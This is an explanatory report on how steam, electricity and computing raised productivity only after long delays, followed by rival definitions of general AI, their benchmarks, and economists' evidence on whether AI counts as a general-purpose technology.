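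US productivity growth revived in the mid-1990s. Output per hour grew by 2.4 percent a year in 1996–2001, up from 1.5 percent in 1991–95. The measured contribution of information technology rose from about 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points, enough to account for the whole increase. More than a third of that extra contribution came from making the equipment more efficiently. But Crafts also cites firm-level research by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, which found that companies using computers gained, after a delay, from reorganising their work, much as electrified factories had.

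The revival lasted about ten years. Syverson (2022) reported in a talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia it fell from 2.2 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2 percent in 2005–21.

### Comparing electricity and computing

The usual dates for the three technologies are as follows:

| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (US) | Computing (US) |
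|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1769 (Watt's patent) | 1870s (industrial dynamo) | 1940s (electronic computer) or 1971 (microprocessor) |
| First commercial use | 1776 | 1882 | Early 1950s |
| Majority use | Between 1830 and 1870 (share of power) | By 1919 (share of factory power) | About 2000 (share of homes) |
| Largest measured gain | 1850–70 | 1919–29 | Mid-1990s to 2004 |

Crafts puts the delay before productivity rose at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and he considers computing's effect quite fast. It looks fast when measured from the microprocessor, but the productivity revival came more than 40 years after the first business computers, a slightly longer delay than electricity's.

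Jovanovic and Rousseau try to date the start of the electricity and computing eras from the same stage of adoption. They begin the electricity era in 1894, when electricity supplied about 1 percent of the power in the median manufacturing industry. They begin the computing era in 1971 by applying the same threshold to computers' share of capital. On these dates, productivity growth surged about 25 years into each era. This match depends on treating a share of horsepower as equivalent to a share of capital, although a factory can run entirely on electricity and computers will never make up most of the capital of a railway or a steelworks.

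In both eras, productivity also grew more slowly than in the preceding decades, while patents and the entry of new firms to the stock market increased. But electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries, even though the price of computing fell far more steeply. Relative to other consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over most of a century, and computers about 10,000 times cheaper in four decades. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that this rapid fall in prices may be one reason firms were slow to buy computers, since a firm that waited a year could get a much better machine for the same money.

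They concluded that the eras were similar enough to expect faster growth in the first half of the 21st century than in the 1950s and 1960s. The economist Robert Gordon disagreed, arguing that information technology did not measure up to electricity. The slowdown after 2004 has so far supported Gordon's view. Economists could not tell from the resemblance between the two slow starts how large the later gains would be or how long they would last.

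### What caused the delays

All three technologies worked poorly or were expensive at first. Before 1885 most electric motors had less than one horsepower, and in 1891 large factories could still run their machinery more cheaply on steam. ETHW's *How They Won the Market*, a history of electric motors, explains that electric drives could compete there only if they did something steam could not easily do. Printers and clothing makers were among the first to use them because they needed clean, steady power. Early computers filled air-conditioned rooms and needed specialist staff.

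Old equipment also had years of use left in it. In his 1990 study, which *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, David blamed slow electrification largely on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose a steam-driven factory costs 10 a year to run. An electric one would cost 6 a year to run and 7 a year to build and finance, or 13 in all, so the owner keeps the old factory. Once it wears out, a new steam factory would cost 10 a year to run and 5 a year to build and finance, or 15 in all, so the electric one is the better choice. American firms built many new plants in the 1920s, which gave them the chance to switch.

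Firms that bought a new technology did not immediately know how to use it well. Manufacturers in the 1880s knew the faults of their line shafts, but they saw the electric motor as a better way to turn the shaft and took years to realize that they could do without the shaft. This kind of learning can continue after most firms have adopted a technology, which helps explain why the productivity surge began only after electricity supplied half of factory power.

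Each technology required different skills. High-pressure steam required better boilermaking. A fault could disrupt a whole electrified plant, so employers had more reason to want experienced, reliable workers. Jovanovic and Rousseau think the main barrier for households considering a personal computer was probably learning to use it.

Building networks and setting standards caused some of the delay. A locomotive was little use without track, and a factory could buy cheap power only if lines connected it to a large generating station. Edison's stations supplied direct current, and alternating current later made it cheaper to send power over long distances. Even then, the lines took years to build, especially in the countryside.

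Law also held back electricity. American power companies grew into efficient regional networks partly by escaping regulation by individual towns, and the real price of their power fell substantially only after about 1914. Patents are a less convincing explanation for steam's delay. Watt's patent expired in 1800, but steam power in Manchester was no cheaper 30 years later.

Finally, a new technology may at first affect too little of the economy to show up in national figures, even if customers notice a large change. Steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock in 1830. If an industry that produces 2 percent of national output doubles its productivity in ten years, it adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of the whole economy.

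Nobody has worked out how many years each cause added to the delay, and adding them up would be a mistake because the causes overlapped. While factory owners waited for their steam engines to wear out, engineers were improving the electric motor and power companies were extending their lines. Removing one cause might have saved little time if the others had remained.

### The productivity J-curve

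Reorganising a firm costs money, and official statistics record most of that cost but not what the firm gets for it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how this affects measured productivity.

In a simple example, an economy turns 100 units of input into 100 units of output. A general-purpose technology arrives, and firms divert 5 units of input to redesigning how they work. Statisticians count the 5 units as input but don't count the redesign as output. When the redesign is finished, the 5 units return to ordinary production and the new methods add 8 units of output.

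| Stage | Input to ordinary production | Input to redesign | Measured output | Measured output per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Redesign | 95 | 5 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 108 | 1.08 |

On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly like a letter J. Statisticians understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. During the redesign, firms produce 95 units of goods and a redesign that cost 5, so productivity has not fallen if the redesign is worth what it cost. Afterwards, the extra 8 units look like a free gain, but they are partly a return on that investment.

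The errors can be temporary. Suppose that each year some firms spend 5 units on redesign while others gain 8 from earlier redesigns. Measured output is then 103 every year. The statistics still leave out the new redesigns, but they no longer show a false fall or rise. In the full model of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), the mismeasurement likewise disappears once investment and capital grow at steady rates.

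A J-curve is hard to recognise before it turns upwards. Suppose the redesign fails and output only returns to 100. Measured output in the second stage is still 95, the same as if the redesign had succeeded, so an economist looking at the dip cannot tell a delayed success from a wasted investment. A dip can also have causes unrelated to the technology. And since the model doesn't set a fixed length for the dip, its supporters can always say that the gains are still to come.

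*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses stock market values to estimate companies' hidden assets. If investors value a company at more than its measured assets are worth, the difference may include useful redesigns and training. After adjusting for the hidden assets tied to computer hardware and software, the paper estimates that US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. However, market values are an imperfect guide to how much firms have learned, because investors can be too optimistic and also pay for monopoly profits. A higher level of productivity also wouldn't explain a slowdown by itself, because the uncounted part would have to have grown faster after the slowdown began than before.

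The model fits electricity best, because the rise in output per unit of capital and engineers' writings about factory layouts are separate evidence of the redesign. It is less useful for early steam, because engines were such a small part of the British economy before 1830 that explaining their small effect on growth does not require a large hidden investment.

### Have the lags shortened?

Three cases are too few to establish a trend. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated an average of 47 years and a median of 35 between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45.

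These figures are not comparable with the 40 years for electricity in American factories. Comin and Hobijn measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, not when it raises productivity there. Their average also includes many poor countries, and the United States and Britain adopted new technologies much sooner than most.

They also had to infer most adoption dates, because records often begin years after a technology arrives. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's use, once they allow for national income, follows a path of roughly this form:

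a + bt + c ln(t − T)

Here t is the current year, T is the year of adoption, and a, b and c are constants. The last term grows quickly just after adoption and then more slowly. If c is 1, it rises by 0.69 between the first year and the second, but by only 0.05 between the 20th year and the 21st. A country where use is still rising steeply must therefore have adopted the technology recently. For steam and motor ships, this method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

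The method gave implausible estimates for 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, such as adoption more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn dropped these and the imprecise estimates, and based their results on the remaining 836 or so.

Adoption lags appear to have shortened. Countries took an average of 4.3 fewer years to adopt a technology for each decade later it was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries studied, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Some of this shortening could be an artifact of the data, which end in 2003 and so cannot include a 60-year lag for a technology invented in 1983. But the trend was almost the same for technologies invented before 1950, for which the data could capture much longer lags, so the shortening is probably real.

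Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag averaged 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. Newer physical equipment did not always have a shorter lag. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars took 37.

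The starting dates explain part of these differences. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 and electric cars from a prototype in 1973, but they date 4G from its commercial launch in 2009, after most of its development was done. Their figures for mobile networks also count everyone living within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it.

The lags have shortened more in developing countries than in advanced economies. In developing countries, the lag fell by about 1.2 percent for each year later that a technology was invented, compared with 0.7 percent in advanced economies. At the slower rate, the lag takes about a century to halve. Use has not caught up to the same extent, and developing countries use the average technology only about half as intensively as advanced economies do. A technology can now reach a country within a few years of its launch, but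 these studies don't measure whether firms there have become quicker at reorganising around it.

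## What does "general" mean in general intelligence?

Electric motors can't solve problems, so factory owners had to work out how to use them. AI researchers have tried since the 1950s to build machines that can solve problems, but they have never agreed on what would make such a machine general. They disagree about which problems it should be able to solve and whether it matters how it acquired its skill.

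### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), in *Report on a general problem-solving program*, described a program they had written two years earlier and named the General Problem Solver. It worked by means-ends analysis, finding a difference between the present situation and the goal, then looking for an action that would reduce it. If something prevented that action, removing the obstacle became a new goal.

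Newell and Simon's everyday example, which appears in teaching notes from Hampshire College, is a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car reduces. The car won't run without a new battery, so the parent's next goal is to get one from a repair shop.

The same procedure solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Three discs sit on the left-hand peg of three, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the right-hand peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Means-ends analysis goes as follows:

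1. The biggest difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. It can't move to the right-hand peg until the other two are on the middle peg, so getting them there becomes the new goal.
2. The medium disc can't move to the middle peg while the small disc is on top of it. Moving the small disc to the right-hand peg becomes the next goal, and nothing prevents that.
3. The program moves the small disc to the right, the medium disc to the middle, and the small disc on top of the medium one.
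4. The large disc can now move to the right-hand peg.
5. The medium disc is still on the wrong peg. The program moves the small disc to the left, the medium disc to the right, and the small disc on top of it, which completes the puzzle in seven moves.

Nothing in the method is specific to discs. Newell and his colleagues wrote the first program that kept its method separate from the facts about any particular puzzle, so the same code could also prove theorems in logic.

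But a person had to supply the facts the program used. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program needed a description of the possible situations and actions, a way to identify differences, and a table linking each difference to actions that might reduce it. For the trip to nursery school, someone would have had to enter that driving reduces the distance to the school, that cars need batteries and that repair shops have batteries. Much of the difficulty of solving a real problem is working out which facts like these matter.

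The program also worked poorly on large problems. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are 10 billion sequences of ten steps. Means-ends analysis ruled out many sequences, but in real-world problems too many remained to search. The General Problem Solver was therefore general in form, because its method applied to any problem that someone could describe in the right terms, but in practice it could solve only a narrow range of problems.

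In the late 1950s, Newell and Simon expected that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Newell then spent much of his career working on the inflexibilities that kept programs from becoming general, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024).

### Reward in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to measure reach. They score a machine by how well it would do in every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that responds to the machine's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. The score is

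Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the machine, which they call an agent, and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more and the sum over infinitely many environments stays finite.

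Suppose there are only two environments, each with a left and a right button. In the first, the left button always pays. In the second, the paying button alternates. One agent always presses left, so it collects 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Another agent spends some time experimenting and collects 0.9 in both. If the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 4 bits long (real ones would be much longer), the weights are 1/8 and 1/16:

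- Always left: (1/8 × 1) + (1/16 × 0.5) = 0.156
- Experimenter: (1/8 × 0.9) + (1/16 × 0.9) = 0.169

The experimenter scores higher overall, although it does worse in the first environment. With infinitely many environments, an agent that can do only one thing falls much further behind. A chess program, for example, gets full reward in chess and very little elsewhere.

However, the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. If the shortest program for the second environment is 6 bits long in another language, that environment's weight falls to 1/64. The agent that always presses left then scores 0.133 and the experimenter 0.127, which reverses their order. Changing the language can alter an environment's complexity only by a limited amount, but that may be enough to change which of two agents ranks higher.

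Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The formula is more useful as a precise definition of generality, one that allows for degrees and does not refer to human beings. Someone still has to decide how much each environment counts, and no choice of weights is neutral.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's measure gives two agents the same score if they would collect the same rewards, even if one has to learn what to do and the other was given the answers by its designers. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought a measure of intelligence should distinguish between them. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. It therefore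 defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places.

In simplified form, a task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at an unfamiliar board game that is equally difficult for both. The first starts with 90 units of relevant knowledge and needs 10 units of practice, while the second starts with 5 and needs 15. Chollet's ratio divides by the total of knowledge and practice, so it is five times as high for the second program, which used 20 units rather than 100. He averages these ratios over a chosen range of tasks,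 so a system is general only relative to that range.

Neither Chollet's full formula nor Legg and Hutter's can be calculated, but Chollet's led to a series of practical tests. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that transforms the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal.

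Models once did very badly on these tests. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 0 percent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores for some models from the second half of 2026, in percent:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
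| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

The best score on the games rose from about 30 percent to almost 100 percent in under two months. Inkling 2 Small solves nearly all of the puzzles in the first test but almost none of the games, which shows that skill at one kind of unfamiliar problem need not carry over to another.

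ARC Prize also measured efficiency by the number of actions taken to complete a level. Before launching the games, it had about 500 members of the public play them, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could complete the games.

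Counting actions leaves out a large part of Chollet's denominator. GPT-6 Astra had learned from a huge amount of text before its first move, and some of that presumably helped. The test's designers tried to limit this advantage by building the games from basic ideas that everyone knows. The model's best run also cost $18,817, enough to pay people for more than 1,000 attempts at a game, including their bonuses.

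ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended. It gave the same warning when it launched the test, so it didn't change its standard in response to the result.

### Comparisons with people

Other definitions compare machines directly with people. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate systems separately on performance and breadth. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each label can apply to a narrow or a general system. Under this scheme, Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion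 in 1997, was a virtuoso narrow system, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was an emerging general one.

Morris and colleagues' scheme rates a system as general only if it reaches the threshold on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. They left the choice of tasks to later researchers, so the scheme provides a vocabulary but no score that one can look up for a 2026 model.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did choose the tasks. They define AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human test results. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI:

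| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The questions are often easy for people. To test long-term memory storage, for example, an examiner might ask what topic came up in yesterday's conversation. Both models scored zero on that ability, although GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website, so the total of 57 is more than a year older than the ARC-AGI scores and doesn't measure current systems.

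A high total can hide an important gap. A model with full marks on nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90 out of 100, but it might still be a poor office assistant because it would forget every client by the next morning. Weighting the abilities equally is a judgement about what matters, as is weighting by program length in Legg and Hutter's formula.

It is also uncertain whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this objection, and adds that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on someone prompting it. Psychologists arrived at the idea of general intelligence by finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a few tests can indicate a person's ability on many more. This pattern may not hold for machines. For example,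 a person with GPT-5's mathematical ability would almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 may not. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the psychological research.

OpenAI defined AGI in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher standard than matching one educated adult, since no single person can do most kinds of work well. The definition also requires autonomy, which Hendrycks and colleagues' tests leave out.

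The most demanding of the recent definitions is that of strong AGI, or roughly "humans in the cloud". Strong AGI is AI that can learn, adapt, generalise, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that does virtually everything they do faster and cheaper. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* gives this definition. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it for Asterisk in 2025 with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly.

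No score on a current test would establish strong AGI. *Common Ground* said it was possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing tests, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. It also said AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, because a system that is right on average can fail badly in unusual cases. Models reached the top of ARC-AGI-3 earlier than the first forecast required. The flight forecast is about reliability in ordinary use, which ARC-AGI-3's games don't measure.

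### Does general intelligence exist?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He thinks people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. People are bad at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He said they seem general to themselves only because the only problems they can think of are ones they can grasp (also reported in Fast Company, 2025).

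A rough calculation supports him. There are 2<sup>400</sup>, or about 10<sup>120</sup>, possible black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels. A rule that sorts them into two groups can put each picture in either group, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of about 10<sup>120</sup>. A human brain has very roughly 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Even if each stored 32 bits, the brain could be in no more than 2 raised to the power of 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> different states, so it could represent almost none of the possible rules.

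Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. This follows from a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem. In the picture example, if every possible rule is equally likely, a learner that has seen some pictures sorted can only guess how to sort the rest. It can succeed only by favouring some rules over others.

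Hassabis considers a system general if its design would let it learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He regards brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation.

This is a weak standard, because a home computer from the 1980s is also an approximate Turing machine. The standard describes generality in form, which the General Problem Solver also had. LeCun made a similar point in his answer, according to a summary by the investment platform Webull. He conceded that the brain could in theory compute anything but said it would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He also called the disagreement largely semantic and objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

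Hassabis made a better argument in his reply about chess. He found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. A mind can solve many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones, without being able to solve every possible problem. Most of the rules that no brain could hold have no pattern, and Legg and Hutter would give each of them practically no weight. LeCun is right that human intelligence isn't universal, but "general" still has meaning as a matter of degree.

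LeCun's own alternative also depends on breadth. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, proposes that researchers aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. The paper argues that AI should specialise instead of doing everything equally well. But a system that could learn any important human skill as efficiently as people do would be general by ARC Prize's definition.

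The two men disagreed less about what AI could do at the time. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, Fortune (2026) reported. Later that year, at Google's I/O conference, he said AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder.

### A property of the system or of the world?

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on their AI as Normal Technology website. They argue that OpenAI's definition doesn't describe an AI system, because whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work depends at least as much on what people build around it and allow it to do as on the system itself. A medical researcher's job, for instance, may include running large experiments on patients. If society never lets an AI system do that, the system can't do the job, however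 capable it is. They call it a "category error" to test a system alone in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

They add that the value of work changes as machines take it over. Suppose work in an economy is worth 100 a year, and an AI system outperforms people at tasks worth 60, so it meets OpenAI's definition. Firms then automate those tasks, and competition cuts their price until they are worth 10. If the other tasks are still worth 40, the system now outperforms people at 10 out of 50, or 20 percent of the work by value. It no longer meets the definition, although the system itself has not changed.

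Both problems can be partly solved. Fixing the list of tasks and their values at a certain date keeps the standard from changing. AGI can also be defined by what a system could do if people gave it the necessary access, just as a surgeon who is barred from operating doesn't immediately lose her skill. Morris and colleagues take this approach when they require a system to show that it could perform the tasks, but not that anyone has deployed it. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem altogether by measuring mental abilities and leaving economic effects to other researchers.

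A definition of AGI based on what a system could do must state the conditions, which can greatly affect the result. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of "harness", the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. At its highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the other. Anyone describing how general the model is should therefore specify the software used with it. Similarly, if a language model that plays chess badly downloads a chess program and wins, it is the model and its tools together that are good at chess.

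Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that some abilities are hard to verify in advance. A laboratory can't reproduce the complications of a real hospital or law firm, so nobody may know whether a system could do the work until people have tried it there. But a system can have an ability before anyone has confirmed it.

In *Common Ground*, Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the objection to strong AGI, which they call a joint property of a system and its environment. They expect that developers could build strong AGI only through a long process of real-world feedback, which would limit the speed of progress. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI can fully automate AI research. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the need for feedback, the resulting ability could still belong to the system. Surgeons, for example, need patients to learn on, but they keep their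 skill when they move to another hospital.

Their objection is strongest against attempts to infer economic effects from a definition. If "AGI" means AI that already does most valuable work, its arrival implies huge economic change, but laboratory tests can't show that it has arrived. If it means AI with a certain set of mental abilities, laboratory tests can show that, but economic change doesn't necessarily follow. A forecaster who uses the second definition to predict when AGI will arrive and the first to describe its consequences has assumed that the economy adopts AI immediately.

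### How the two kinds of generality combine

The economists' sense of "general" and the AI researchers' sense can occur together or separately:

| | Can it solve many kinds of problem? | Is it a general-purpose technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No | Yes |
| The General Problem Solver | In form, but only small problems in practice | No |
| A capable AI system kept in a laboratory | Yes | No |
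| A human worker | Yes | No, because a person is not a technology |

The human worker is the most familiar general problem-solver, and every industry employs people. But nobody invented people, and an employer can't copy a good accountant or expect a cheaper version next year. An AI system that could learn almost any job would have obvious uses in almost every industry if its owner released it at a price that firms would pay. Because the owner might not do so, general intelligence does not entail economic generality. Economic generality does not entail general intelligence either, since electricity is used throughout the economy and has no intelligence. Whether one kind of generality makes the other more likely is a separate question, as is whether AI with a worker's abilities would spread like a technology or like a worker.

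## Does AI meet the economists' test?

To count as a general-purpose technology, AI has to be useful in many industries, keep improving, and spur invention among its users. Economists have looked for evidence of all three, but "AI" in their studies ranges from the machine learning that chose advertisements in the 2010s to the language models of 2026. A result for one kind of AI may not apply to another.

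### Breadth

The best-known evidence on breadth comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who asked how many of the tasks in American jobs a language model could speed up. They used O*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. They counted a task as "exposed" if the technology could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. Exposure is direct if the model alone would be enough, but some tasks are exposed only if someone builds additional software on top of the model.

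The researchers and a group of annotators who had worked with OpenAI's models rated the tasks with the language models of early 2023 in mind. GPT-4 rated them separately. Most of the extra software did not exist yet, so the researchers calculated three versions of the result. The table applies each version to an imaginary job with ten tasks, two directly exposed and four that would need extra software, and gives the actual result for all tasks.

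| What counts as exposed | Imaginary job | All tasks, human judges | All tasks, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| Direct exposure, plus half of the tasks that need extra software | 40% | 31% | 35% |
| Both kinds in full | 60% | 47% | 56% |

Under the middle version, about 80 percent of workers have jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed, and 19 percent have jobs in which at least half are. Exposure is highest in industries that process information and lower in manufacturing, farming and mining.

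The judgements about single tasks are rough. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed 81 percent of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but each put only about 15 percent of tasks in that category, so labelling tasks at random in those proportions would have produced about 75 percent agreement. The human judges also knew more about language models than about most of the jobs. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed much better on the averages for whole occupations.

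A more basic limit is that exposure measures only potential use. An accountant's invoicing counts as exposed even if her employer bans chatbots. By the same standard, most factory machines were exposed to the electric motor in the 1880s, decades before electric motors powered most of them.

Job advertisements are closer to actual use, because they show which skills employers are trying to hire. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, used 202 million American advertisements from 2010 to 2019 to compare 21 emerging technologies, including machine learning, blockchain and 3D printing. They looked for all three of the economists' criteria:

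- For breadth, they measured how evenly the advertisements that mentioned a technology were spread across industries.
- For improvement, they counted the research jobs among those advertisements and calculated their share of the total.
- For users' inventions, they measured how evenly the research jobs were spread across industries.

In 2019, machine learning had more research jobs than any other technology, and those jobs were the most widely spread. When all jobs are counted, it ranked about fifth for spread, behind technologies such as telecommunications and robotics. Many advertisements for machine learning jobs also asked for related skills such as data science, so Goldfarb and colleagues treat these technologies as a cluster. They conclude that the cluster is "relatively likely" to be a general-purpose technology. Blockchain and 3D printing looked much less likely.

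The method ranks technologies but has no threshold for counting as general-purpose, so machine learning could rank first and still not qualify. A research job that uses machine learning doesn't necessarily involve improving it, just as most biologists who use microscopes don't improve them. A technology's rank can also change quickly. Machine learning would not have stood out in 2010, when few employers outside a handful of industries wanted it. The data also end three years before the release of ChatGPT, so they cover programs that found patterns and made predictions, and provide little evidence about systems that write text or code.

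### Improvement

Improvement is the easiest criterion to establish. AI models have become much more capable, as their scores on the ARC-AGI tests show, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year.

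They found the cheapest model that could reach each score at different dates, using five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents per question. Costs fell more slowly for games (7- to 10-fold a year) and faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold).

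Costs also fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. A business that uses AI for something models have done well for years should therefore expect smaller savings than the average implies.

Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and it cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold for one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Even the lowest of these is fast by historical standards, since the 10,000-fold fall in computer prices over four decades averaged 1.26-fold a year.

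Some of the fall in price may come from AI companies selling below cost to win customers rather than from better technology. The estimates also measure the price of a test score, whereas a business needs finished work. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that in November 2026 it tried six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

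If people have to check what a model produces, cheaper models may save a business little. Suppose a report costs $1 in AI use and $50 in an expert's time to check it. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI would cut the total by less than 2 percent, from $51 to about $50.08. A model whose output took half as long to check would save $25.

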